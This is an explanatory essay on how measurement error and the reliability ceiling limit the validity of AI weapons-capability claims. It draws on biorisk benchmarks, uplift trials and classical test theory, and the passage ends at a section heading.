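# How measurement unreliability caps the validity of weapons-capability claims

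## What weapons-capability claims say and why their outcome is not observed

A weapons-capability claim says that an AI system can, or cannot, materially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. AI companies publish these claims when they release a model, and use them to decide who gets access and what the model should refuse. The evidence is mostly test scores, and every score contains some random error, so the score changes when the same test is run again. Classical test theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this error. It was developed for school and intelligence tests, but its algebra uses only scores, so it also applies to AI systems.

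A typical claim is that a model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies often write something more guarded. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic as saying that it put its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out the risk. OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as meaningful help to a novice in creating severe harm. In wording preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, OpenAI said that it had no "definitive evidence" of a model reaching that level and was taking a precautionary approach. In November 2026 the company said without qualification that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from the system card, the safety document that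 accompanies a release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator SecureBio, instead compares Astra with earlier models and describes mixed changes and no distinct step change in biological capability.

A weapons-capability claim links a test score to a construct and a criterion. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, an OpenAI model for biology and drug development, scored 85.0% on a test of biological-risk knowledge. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on that test is 80%. The construct is the property that the test should measure but that nobody observes directly, in this case the ability to help a novice with a biological weapon. The criterion is the outcome outside the test that the scores should track. For a weapons claim, it is what would happen if people who wanted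 such a weapon used the system, compared with what they would manage with other tools. Evaluators call that difference uplift.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses "criterion" more loosely, for anything directly measurable, but draws the same distinction between what a test records and what people conclude from it. In its example, a high score on Olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra and much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The second conclusion needs more support because it goes further beyond what the test records. A conclusion about weapons goes further still, so it needs even more support.

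### Four kinds of evidence

Question sets are the most common kind of evaluation. The evaluator gives the model closed questions, and software grades the answers. In the model documents Ho and Berg surveyed, such benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory troubleshooting, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. Ho and Berg thought the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, by contrast, was closer to a science quiz. They treat a poor score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but consider a good score ambiguous.

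In an agent task, a model uses tools to carry out a long job. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an agent task that the firm Sequitur Research ran. The model worked through a simulated laboratory project on harmless stand-in organisms, without further steering after the run started. The project would take weeks in reality. The simulation assumed a well-resourced facility. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result on this task.

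A third approach is to have people write plans, with or without a model's help, and have experts grade them. Anthropic's acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4 was a text-based exercise of this kind, scored on a rubric. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline. Ho and Berg could not make sense of this threshold, since five times 25% is 125% and Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of the scale. Sometimes experts give only a verdict, as when OpenAI invited two specialists in pandemic science to probe a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They judged the model weak at open-ended threat ideation.

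Human trials in a laboratory come closest to the outcome. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted hands-on tasks, some with language models and some with the internet alone. Overall success rates did not differ significantly. Even in this trial, success at a step depended on how someone coded it. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues later re-examined the participants' notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). Of the 60 people in the model group who reached one preparatory step, 56 had passed under the original coding, but the new coding found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked.

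It is unclear how far any of this applies to the real world. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory from start to finish. Anthropic, as quoted by Ho and Berg, says it is not sure how measured uplift translates into real uplift and that its best estimates rest on a probabilistic model. A laboratory trial reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. It may overstate uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and it may understate uplift because eight weeks is short and volunteers lack an attacker's motivation.

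### Why nobody observes the criterion

Nobody can check a weapons-capability claim the way an employer can check an entrance test, by waiting a year and comparing scores with job performance.

Attacks are rare. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project or released a pathogen. Public evidence about people using a model's help is also thin. Playtech.ro's *AI ar putea schimba regulile jocului în dezvoltarea armelor biologice*, which is not a strong source, mentions an alleged 2025 plot in India in which suspects may have used AI tools, and adds that it is unclear how useful the answers were. A few such stories cannot yield a correlation, which needs a score and an outcome for each of many systems, with outcomes that differ. If the recorded outcome for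 every system is "no attack", the outcome has zero variance and its correlation with the scores is undefined, regardless of the test's quality. The lack of attacks would not show that the systems were harmless either, because an attack also requires somebody who wants to carry one out.

Researchers cannot stage attempts to observe the outcome. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing or producing biological weapons, and a realistic attempt would create the danger the evaluation is meant to prevent. Evaluations therefore use harmless organisms and partial tasks.

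Most people cannot see the relevant records that do exist. OpenAI withheld the specific findings of its two pandemic experts, saying that publishing them could itself pose a safety risk. Companies see some suspicious conversations but rarely learn what came of them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with Claude "could support biological weapons development", but Playtech.ro points out that legitimate laboratories do similar research to anticipate pandemics. Even an attack might not provide clear evidence. A notice in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* says that attribution methods have advanced since the 2001 anthrax attacks, but that investigators are still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next one. Determining which software the attacker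 had used, and whether it made a difference, would be even harder.

When the outcome is not observed, people may be tempted to treat the score as the outcome. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that developers treat measures such as the refusal rate as real-world results, although halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. They also note that benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval, which hides the random error too.

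### True scores, error and reliability

Classical test theory starts by splitting an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a system would get if the same measurement were repeated endlessly. For human test-takers this is largely a thought experiment, since people remember the questions and get tired. A model with fixed weights (the parameters that determine its behaviour) can start afresh each time, so an evaluator can get closer to the average by repeating the test. Individual scores do vary around that average. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which uses 542 prompts to test when models refuse biology questions, notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

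*Reliability* (Revelle and Condon, 2014) cautions that a "true score" is not a Platonic truth, because it includes any constant bias in the procedure. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a test called World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2% after finding that the original run allowed web search while the comparison models' runs did not. If nobody had noticed, every repetition would have allowed web search, and any part of the 2.4-point difference that came from it would have stayed in the true score, T.

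The model assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores. The first part follows from the definition, since T is the average and E is what is left over. The second lets the variances add. In general Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E) + 2Cov(T, E), and with the covariance at zero the last term drops out. Reliability, written ρ, is then the share of the observed variance that comes from differences in true scores:

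ρ = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance between systems reflects true-score differences and 30% is error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of language models as graders, treats values above 0.7 as acceptable, a threshold set by convention rather than derived mathematically.

Validity, in the broad sense that Salaudeen and colleagues adopt, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores. In the narrow sense, which can be used in calculations, it is the validity coefficient, the correlation between the scores and a criterion. An invented example with four systems shows how much validity and reliability can differ. Suppose someone could observe the missing outcome and count how many novices in ten each system would really help.

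| System | True score T | Error E | Observed score X | Novices helped, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +5 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 50 | −5 | 45 | 1 |
| C | 60 | −5 | 55 | 7 |
| D | 70 | +5 | 75 | 3 |

The errors sum to zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores. Var(T) is 125 and Var(E) is 25, so Var(X) is 150 and the reliability is 125/150, or about 0.83, which most testers would accept. The correlation between X and the last column is exactly zero, so the test consistently measures something that has no linear relation to the help novices get. Adding 20 points to every true score, as a leaky question set might, leaves the reliability unchanged but moves system D from 75 to 95, above a threshold of 80.

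Real graders can be reliable and still inaccurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve language models as essay markers. Nine were dependable enough after marking an essay once, and the other three after marking it twice. But on three of the four sets of essays, even the best model's errors were no smaller than the disagreement between two trained human raters. Marking the essays again would have made the scores more precise without removing their bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, argues that reliability is necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while missing much of what it should cover.

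### Whose scores, under which procedure

Reliability is a property of scores from a particular population under a particular procedure, not of a test alone. If we replace the four systems in the example with a group whose true scores have a variance of 25 instead of 125, and the error variance stays at 25, reliability falls from 0.83 to 0.50 even though the questions are the same. This matters for weapons evaluations because Ho and Berg found that most public biology benchmarks saturate quickly. As the leading models approach the maximum score, the differences between them shrink, and reliability falls unless the error shrinks in proportion.

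The procedure matters as much. OpenAI's 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6 counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate ability that safety training may hide. Without that adjustment, the model scored 78.3%, which is on the other side of the threshold. GPT-6 Astra has the same weights but refuses 29.2% of the questions, compared with 9.4% for GPT-Rosalind-6, and it scored 63.3%. All three scores come from one set of weights, but each combination of refusal setting and scoring rule has its own true score. The unadjusted scores use the most frequent of 32 answers to each question, which should reduce run-to-run error compared with a single attempt.

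What counts as error is partly the evaluator's choice. The psychologist Truman Kelley wrote in 1942 that a reliability coefficient contains "a belief or point of view of the investigator". Revelle and Condon quote him with approval and ask "reliability over what?", to which the answer might be occasions, questions or raters. In SecureBio's tracking, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. An evaluator who wants to know the model's usual behaviour over the autumn would treat the jump as noise, while one who wants to know how it behaves this week would treat it as a change in the true score.

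In 1904, Charles Spearman made the original argument that random error weakens a measurement's correlations with everything else, so reliability limits validity. He also saw how to estimate reliability without knowing any true scores. If two measurements share the same true scores and have independent errors of equal variance, the correlation between them equals the reliability. Neither measurement has to be a criterion, so the idea is useful for weapons-capability claims, where evaluators can produce more scores but cannot produce the outcome.

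## How random error lowers the correlation between a score and any outcome

Spearman argued in 1904 that imperfect measurements of two sets of true values correlate less strongly than the true values do, because the measurements are connected only through those values. He called this weakening attenuation. *Disattenuation magic* (Del Giudice, 2024) reprints the page with his argument, which also contains a formula for correcting attenuation. A few lines of algebra show how much random error lowers a correlation and set an upper limit on the validity coefficient of any test.

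### The attenuation formula

X = T + E still stands for a system's observed score. The outcome needs a similar equation, because records of outcomes contain errors too:

Y = U + F

Here Y is the recorded outcome, U is its true score and F is random error. In a hypothetical weapons evaluation trial with ten novices, Y could be the number of novices the system helped, and U the average of that number over endless repetitions of the trial.

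A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of two variances:

r(X,Y) = Cov(X,Y) / √(Var(X) × Var(Y))

Random error affects the top and bottom of this fraction differently. On the top, the covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of every pair of parts:

Cov(X,Y) = Cov(T,U) + Cov(T,F) + Cov(E,U) + Cov(E,F)

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the last three terms are zero, which leaves:

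Cov(X,Y) = Cov(T,U)

On the bottom, the errors stay:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Var(Y) = Var(U) + Var(F)

Errors that push different systems' scores in opposite directions can cancel in a covariance, but not in a variance, which adds up squares. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast cells, gives the same explanation for why noisy laboratory measurements understate a correlation.

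The last step is to write Cov(T,U) as r(T,U) × √(Var(T) × Var(U)) and put it into the fraction:

r(X,Y) = r(T,U) × √(Var(T) / Var(X)) × √(Var(U) / Var(Y))

Var(T) / Var(X) is the reliability of the score, ρ_X, and Var(U) / Var(Y) is the reliability of the outcome record, ρ_Y. This gives the attenuation formula:

r(X,Y) = r(T,U) × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y)

The derivation needs five covariances to be zero. Classical test theory already sets Cov(T,E) and Cov(U,F) to zero. Whether Cov(T,F), Cov(E,U) and Cov(E,F) are zero depends on how people collected the data. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, explicitly assumes that, among the true values and the errors, only the true values correlate with each other. If one grader marks both the test and the outcome, E and F may be related, and the observed correlation can exceed what the formula allows. The formula also requires all its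 quantities to come from the same population and procedure, and it covers only straight-line relationships because correlation measures only those.

### The reliability ceiling

To find the highest correlation a test could reach, suppose that the true scores track the outcome perfectly, so that r(T,U) = 1, and that someone recorded the outcome without error, so that ρ_Y = 1. The formula shrinks to:

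r(X,Y) = √ρ_X

This is the reliability ceiling. A weaker relationship between true scores and outcomes, or more error in measuring the outcomes, can only lower the correlation below it. The expression has no term for the outcome, so an evaluator can calculate the ceiling without a criterion.

| Reliability of the score | Ceiling on the correlation with any criterion | Largest share of criterion variance explained |
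|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 90% |

The last column shows the square of the ceiling, and this equals the reliability. A squared correlation is the share of the variance in one variable that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. With a reliability of 0.5, even a test that measures exactly the right thing leaves half of the variance in outcomes unexplained.

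In the earlier example, the four invented systems' scores had a reliability of 0.83. If their outcomes followed the true scores perfectly, with the systems helping, say, 4, 5, 6 and 7 novices out of ten, the correlation between observed scores and outcomes would be 0.91, the square root of 0.83. Only the errors in the scores would keep it below 1. The original outcomes had a correlation of zero with the same scores, so a high ceiling on the correlation is not evidence that a test is valid.

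A test's validity can exceed its reliability, although people sometimes shorten the rule to "validity cannot exceed reliability". Lane, in *Measurement*, asks how a test could correlate with something else as highly as it correlates with a parallel form of itself. It can because the parallel form also has random error. If the reliability is 0.81, the error in each form multiplies the correlation by 0.9, so two forms correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the criterion has no error, only the test's error lowers the correlation, which can then reach 0.90. Lane thinks this is very unlikely in practice, since it would take a perfectly reliable measure of the same construct.

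*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* derives the square root another way, from the correlation between observed scores and true scores, which is also √ρ. The ceiling therefore means that no outside variable whose errors are unrelated to the test's can correlate with the observed scores more highly than the true scores do.

The mistaken version of the rule is too strict. Someone who used it would think a correlation of 0.6 was impossible for a test with a reliability of 0.5, although the ceiling is 0.71.

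Because the ceiling is the square root of the score's reliability, it rises most when reliability is low. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the ceiling by 0.16, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by about 0.05. *A standard for test reliability in group research* accordingly finds that raising reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect on results. That is reasonable for research on groups, where the correlation is the result, but less reassuring for a company deciding about a single model. At a reliability of 0.8, the best possible prediction of the outcome still has a typical error about 45% as large as it would be with no test (the square root of the unexplained 20%).

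The ceiling, like reliability, depends on the population being measured. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a grader that marks short answers against a checklist and gets 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, a rate measured on a real language model. Zhu held that error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a common estimate of reliability from a single run of a test, rose from 0.01 for the most uniform set of answers to 0.68 for the most varied. Taken at face value, these estimates imply ceilings of about 0.1 and 0.82, respectively. A developer who estimated reliability on a mixture of very weak and very strong models would get a ceiling that is too high for comparing only the three or four newest ones.

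### When the outcome is noisy too

The ceiling assumes that the outcome is recorded without error, which no laboratory trial achieves. An invented example with error in both the score and the outcome shows how quickly the correlation falls.

Suppose the true scores of a group of systems on a biology benchmark have a standard deviation of 8 points, and random error has a standard deviation of 6. Then Var(X) is 64 + 36 = 100, and the reliability of the scores is 64/100 = 0.64. Suppose also that someone runs a trial with ten novices for each system. The true number of novices helped has a standard deviation of 1.5. The trial's random error has a standard deviation of 2 and comes from luck in who volunteers and mistakes in recording what they did. Then Var(Y) is 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, and the reliability of the outcome record is 2.25/6.25 = 0.36.

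Let the true correlation be 0.70, so that Cov(T,U) is 0.70 × 8 × 1.5 = 8.4. The evaluator would observe:

r(X,Y) = 8.4 / (10 × 2.5) = 0.34

The attenuation formula gives the same answer, since 0.70 × √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.70 × 0.48 = 0.34. The benchmark's true scores explain 49% of the real differences in help, but the observed correlation makes them appear to explain only 11%. Removing all the error from the benchmark would raise the observed correlation to 0.42, while removing it from the trial instead would raise it to 0.56, so the evaluator would gain more here by improving the trial.

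Real measurements can be noisier still. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, studied laboratory tests of mental control, such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Across 24 such tasks, they estimated that the noise from trial to trial was about eight times as great as the real variability between people. In an illustration with 200 hypothetical people and typical noise, a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks came out as 0.33. Published correlations between the Stroop task and a similar one, the flanker task, range from −0.05 to 0.23. These low values could mean that the tasks measure different abilities, as some psychologists argue, or they could result from noise. Rouder and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right, even with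 more elaborate statistical models.

Collecting data on more people does not correct the lowered correlation. Spearman (1910) repeated that the disturbance is "not in the least bettered by making the series longer". The attenuation formula has no term for the number of people or systems. Testing a hundred systems instead of ten therefore gives a more precise estimate of a correlation that is still too low, which Rouder and colleagues describe as "high confidence in a greatly biased estimate".

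Repeating the measurement on each system and averaging the results does help, because it shrinks Var(E). If the benchmark error in the example comes entirely from independent variation between runs, averaging four runs cuts its variance from 36 to 9. The reliability then rises from 0.64 to 0.88, and the ceiling from 0.80 to 0.94.

The effect also appears when researchers remove data from real tests. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* describes an experiment in which researchers drew smaller and smaller subsets of people's responses, a thousand times at each level of reliability, and correlated pairs of tasks each time. The less reliable subsets gave lower correlations on average than the full data, although a single small sample can give a correlation above the true one by chance.

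### Correcting for attenuation

Turning the attenuation formula around gives Spearman's correction:

r(T,U) = r(X,Y) / √(ρ_X × ρ_Y)

Schmidt and Hunter, in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, illustrate how random error lowers a correlation with two researchers who each test 3,000 people on perceptual speed and general mental ability. One reports a correlation of 0.45 and the other 0.30, a gap too large to be due to chance in samples of that size. But the first used scales with a reliability of 0.90, while the second used shorter scales with a reliability of 0.60. Dividing each correlation by the reliability of its scales gives 0.50 in both studies, so the difference in reliability explains the whole gap.

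The correction estimates the correlation between true scores, which are the averages a researcher would get from endless repetitions of each measurement. Schmidt and Hunter go further and call it the correlation between the underlying constructs, because they argue that true scores usually follow the constructs closely enough. That is hard to assume for weapons evaluations, because a true score includes any constant bias. If a question set rewards the wrong knowledge, the correction removes the effect of random error, but the correlation still describes the wrong knowledge.

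The correction also leaves the scores as noisy as they were. In the benchmark example, a corrected correlation of 0.70 would be a good reason to make the benchmark and the trial more reliable. But a company that has to decide about a model today has only the noisy benchmark score, which would correlate at 0.56 even with a perfect record of the outcome.

Correlations corrected for unreliability sometimes exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The most common reason, according to Schmidt and Hunter, is sampling error. If two sets of true scores correlate perfectly and each measurement has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation should be 0.5, but a particular sample might give 0.6, which the correction turns into 1.2. When the true correlation is 1, about half of corrected values will be above 1. Rouder and colleagues ran a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80 and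 realistic noise. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% were above 1.

The other reason is that researchers sometimes use the wrong reliability. Suppose a researcher splits a test into odd and even questions, and the halves correlate at 0.5. That is the reliability of a test half as long, and the reliability of the full test is about 0.67. If the full test correlates at 0.75 with a perfectly measured criterion, dividing by √0.5 gives 1.06, while dividing by √0.67 gives 0.92.

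Schmidt and Hunter set any corrected correlation above 1 to exactly 1. This keeps the correlation within its possible range but makes a very imprecise estimate look like a perfect relationship. Dividing by a small number enlarges the sampling error along with the correlation. With twenty systems, the observed correlation of 0.34 in the benchmark example would have a standard error of about 0.2. Dividing by 0.48 gives a corrected correlation of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.4, even if the evaluator knows both reliabilities exactly. Corrected values above 1 would be common, and so would values low enough to suggest that the benchmark was nearly useless.

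Psychologists disagree about whether to correct correlations for unreliability. Schmidt and Hunter want researchers to do it routinely. They say critics who call corrected correlations "not real data" fail to distinguish scores from what the scores measure. According to *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh objected in 2002 and preferred to estimate the errors and the underlying variables together in one model, but the two approaches should lead to almost the same conclusion. Neither approach solves the problem of small or noisy samples. The models that Rouder and colleagues built did better than Spearman's correction but still could not estimate the correlation precisely.

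Unrelated errors in two variables always pull their correlation towards zero, but when researchers predict an outcome from several scores at once, error can also make a score look more useful than it is. Schmidt and Hunter describe one of their own studies, in which tests of specific aptitudes, such as verbal and spatial ability, seemed to improve predictions of job performance beyond a test of general ability. After they corrected every correlation for error, the specific aptitudes added nothing. Error in the general test had hidden part of what general ability explained, and the specific tests had accounted for that part instead. The same could happen if an evaluator used a noisy measure of general capability together with a biology benchmark. The benchmark might seem to contribute something specific to biology when it was only compensating for error in the general measure.

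### Working backwards from an observed correlation

Spearman pointed out in a footnote in 1904 that inverting his formula gives a measure of how accurate the observations are. Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, develops the idea for aviation researchers, who often cannot afford to bring pilots back to a flight simulator for a second session. Since r(T,U) cannot be greater than 1, the attenuation formula implies:

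ρ_X × ρ_Y ≥ r(X,Y)²

If a test correlates at 0.6 with some other measurement, the product of the two reliabilities is at least 0.36. Neither reliability can exceed 1, so each must also be at least 0.36. If the two measurements are equally reliable, each has a reliability of at least 0.6. These minimums rise if the true correlation is less than perfect. With a true correlation of 0.8, the product would have to be (0.6 / 0.8)² ≈ 0.56. In Trafimow's example, an index of fighter pilots' abilities correlates at 0.70 with their performance in a simulator. The product is at least 0.49, the same as for two measurements that each have a reliability of 0.70.

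Some researchers use this floor as an estimate. According to *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment*, the usual way to estimate the reliability of a single question is to correlate it with a longer questionnaire on the same subject, assume that the true correlation is 1, and solve for the question's reliability. If the observed correlation is 0.6 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.9, the estimate is 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40. The true correlation is usually below 1, so this method tends to underestimate the question's reliability.

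The inequality holds for correlations in a whole population, but evaluators have only samples. A correlation of 0.6 across twenty AI systems has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. At the bottom of that interval, the guaranteed minimum for the product of the two reliabilities drops from 0.36 to about 0.05, which is too low to be useful. The inference also assumes that the two measurements' errors are unrelated, because measurements that share errors can correlate well even if neither is reliable.

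An observed correlation higher than the reliabilities allow is a warning sign. Lane cites a 2009 paper by Vul and colleagues, which found that many studies had reported correlations between brain scans and personality measures above this limit. On closer inspection, those studies had serious flaws in their data analysis.

Trafimow argues that a researcher who finds a strong correlation can do without reliability figures, since poor measurements would have made it weaker. A researcher who wants to show that two things are barely related needs those figures, because poor measurements can make a strong relationship look weak. For example, if the product of the two measures' reliabilities is only 0.35, an observed correlation of 0.29 implies a true correlation of about 0.49. Similarly, if a biology benchmark correlates weakly with novices' success in the laboratory, the benchmark may measure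 the wrong thing, but noise is an equally good explanation unless the reliability of both the benchmark and the laboratory results is known.

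## Applying the ceiling when no weapons outcome can be observed

To correct a correlation for error, or to work backwards from it, a researcher needs a correlation to start with. Weapons-capability claims do not come with one, because nobody has recorded the outcome. The reliability ceiling applies to them anyway, and the argument for this has four steps:

1. A test's scores cannot correlate above √ρ with any criterion that is unrelated to the random error in those scores.
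2. Evaluators can estimate ρ from the test's own scores, without any data about the criterion.
3. The outcome behind a weapons-capability claim is unrelated to the random error in the scores.
4. The correlation between the scores and that outcome is therefore at most √ρ, even though nobody has observed the outcome.

Steps 1 and 2 need no outcome data, because the formula for the ceiling has no term for the outcome. Step 3 needs more care. The outcome is what people who wanted a weapon would achieve with each system. That can differ between systems even if no attacks occur, so the correlation exists although its value is unknown. The error and the outcome could still become related if the score changed the outcome. For example, if a dangerous model scored unusually low by chance and the company therefore released it with weak safeguards, the random error would have helped cause the resulting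 harm. An evaluator can avoid this by defining the outcome for fixed access and safeguards, so that it does not depend on what the company does with the score.

Step 2 requires the reliability of the score people actually use. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test specialists, stresses reporting error on the scale used for decisions, because changing the scale can alter the results markedly. If a company only checks whether a model passed 80%, the relevant error is how often repeating the test would change that verdict. A model with a true score of 40% can fail every time even if its score is noisy, while a model with a true score of 79% may pass or fail by luck.

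Often nobody has published the figure that step 2 needs. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may be lower. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a broader review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without some estimate of reliability, a reader knows that a ceiling exists but can't calculate it.

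### What the ceiling can decide

Low reliability can disprove a strong claim about what a test's scores mean. If the claim requires a correlation of at least c with the outcome, the scores need a reliability of at least c². Suppose an evaluator says that a benchmark accounts for most of the variance in how much different systems would help an attacker. "Most" means more than half, so the reliability must be above 0.5. If repeated testing shows that it is 0.4, the benchmark can account for at most 40% of the variance, and the claim is false whatever the outcomes would have been.

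This refutes the claim about the scores, but it does not show whether any of the systems is dangerous. The same scores may still support a more modest claim. For example, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.4 might separate the weakest systems from the strongest. Salaudeen and colleagues criticise the habit of concluding that a measurement supports nothing because it fails to support the broad claim its designers intended.

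High reliability cannot establish a claim in the same way, as the four invented systems showed. Caban gives the example of a program that grades answers by searching for the right word. If a model were asked for the capital of France and answered "Madrid, not Paris", the program would mark it correct every time because the answer contains "Paris".

If the outcome is recorded perfectly, its correlation with the test scores is r(T,U) × √ρ, where r(T,U) is the test's relevance, or how closely its true scores follow the outcome. Nobody knows r(T,U) for a weapons test, so the table shows the resulting correlation for several possible values.

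| Relevance, r(T,U) | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Raising the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the correlation by about 26% in every row. Removing the remaining error would add another 12%, while the unknown relevance could change the correlation by a factor of three. If a test has a reliability of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.3, eliminating error entirely would raise the correlation to 0.30, but raising the relevance to 0.4 would bring it to 0.36. Caban proposes 0.80 as the minimum agreement between graders for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. That is a sensible minimum, but a test that meets it could still be nearly useless for predicting the outcome.

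### Why reliability comes first

Psychologists have long had to validate tests without a good criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out a method they called construct validation. The researcher states what the construct should and should not correlate with, and checks those predictions. In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam, at 0.45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career plans. Together, these results make it reasonable to think that the test measures a tendency to be anxious, even though none of the measures is the criterion for anxiety.

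All of these predictions are about correlations, so the ceiling limits each of them. If the test had a reliability of 0.25, its ceiling would be 0.50, and it could not correlate at 0.68 with the anxiety scale except by chance. Since noise alone could explain a weak correlation, the researcher needs to know the reliability before interpreting the rest of the evidence.

Reliability also affects the bounds that Cronbach and Meehl put on how much of a test reflects its construct. They imagine a test of creativity, which they define as unrelated to knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of its variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. If it correlates at 0.60 with success on a practical puzzle that needs some creativity, they tentatively put the relevant share at 36% or more. The share would then be between 36% and 84%, but the upper figure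 still includes random error. If the creativity test has a reliability of 0.7, another 30% of its variance is noise, and the maximum falls to 54%.

The same subtraction can leave little of a biology benchmark's variance for capability specific to biology. Suppose an evaluator wants to measure that specific capability, and the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and correlates at 0.8 with a perfectly measured general capability. Then 20% of the benchmark's variance is noise and 64% reflects general capability. Only 16% remains for anything specific to biology, so the benchmark's correlation with that specific capability is at most 0.40. The evaluator could fairly reply that general capability also helps an attacker, but a high score on the biology benchmark would then mostly reflect general capability.

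Work on ordinary benchmarks suggests that biology benchmarks may agree with each other because they all reflect the size of the language models tested. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted statistical models to scores from a public leaderboard. Such models can separate underlying capabilities from measurement error without any outside criterion. The standard kind, which psychologists use for human abilities, produced one dominant factor that appeared to represent the size of the language models. When Kearns added size to the analysis explicitly, the resulting capability estimates predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size but ignore measurement error.

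The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the professional rules for testing people published by the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies, also treats reliability as a limit on validity. According to the *Standards*, inconsistent scores have limited potential to predict criteria or support good decisions. Scores need to be more precise when the consequences are greater, especially when a decision is hard to reverse. Less reliable scores may be enough if other information can confirm the decision. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so by this reasoning it needs more precise scores than a company that can withdraw access.

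If a test predicts its criterion well enough, the Standards also allow its users to infer that it is precise enough for that purpose. Weapons evaluators cannot make this inference because nobody observes the criterion for a weapons claim, so they have to show reliability directly.

Although an evaluator needs to know a test's reliability first, higher reliability is not always better. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency, where all the questions in a test give similar results, may lower validity. An evaluator could make a biology benchmark very consistent by filling it with rewordings of one question, but it would then cover only a small part of the subject. If this raised the reliability from 0.5 to 0.95 and cut the relevance from 0.6 to 0.3, the correlation with the outcome would fall from 0.42 to 0.29. The Standards accept lower reliability in exchange for relevance,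 since graded performances tend to be less reliable than multiple-choice questions but can measure the thing of interest more directly.

### Moss, Mislevy and expert red-teaming

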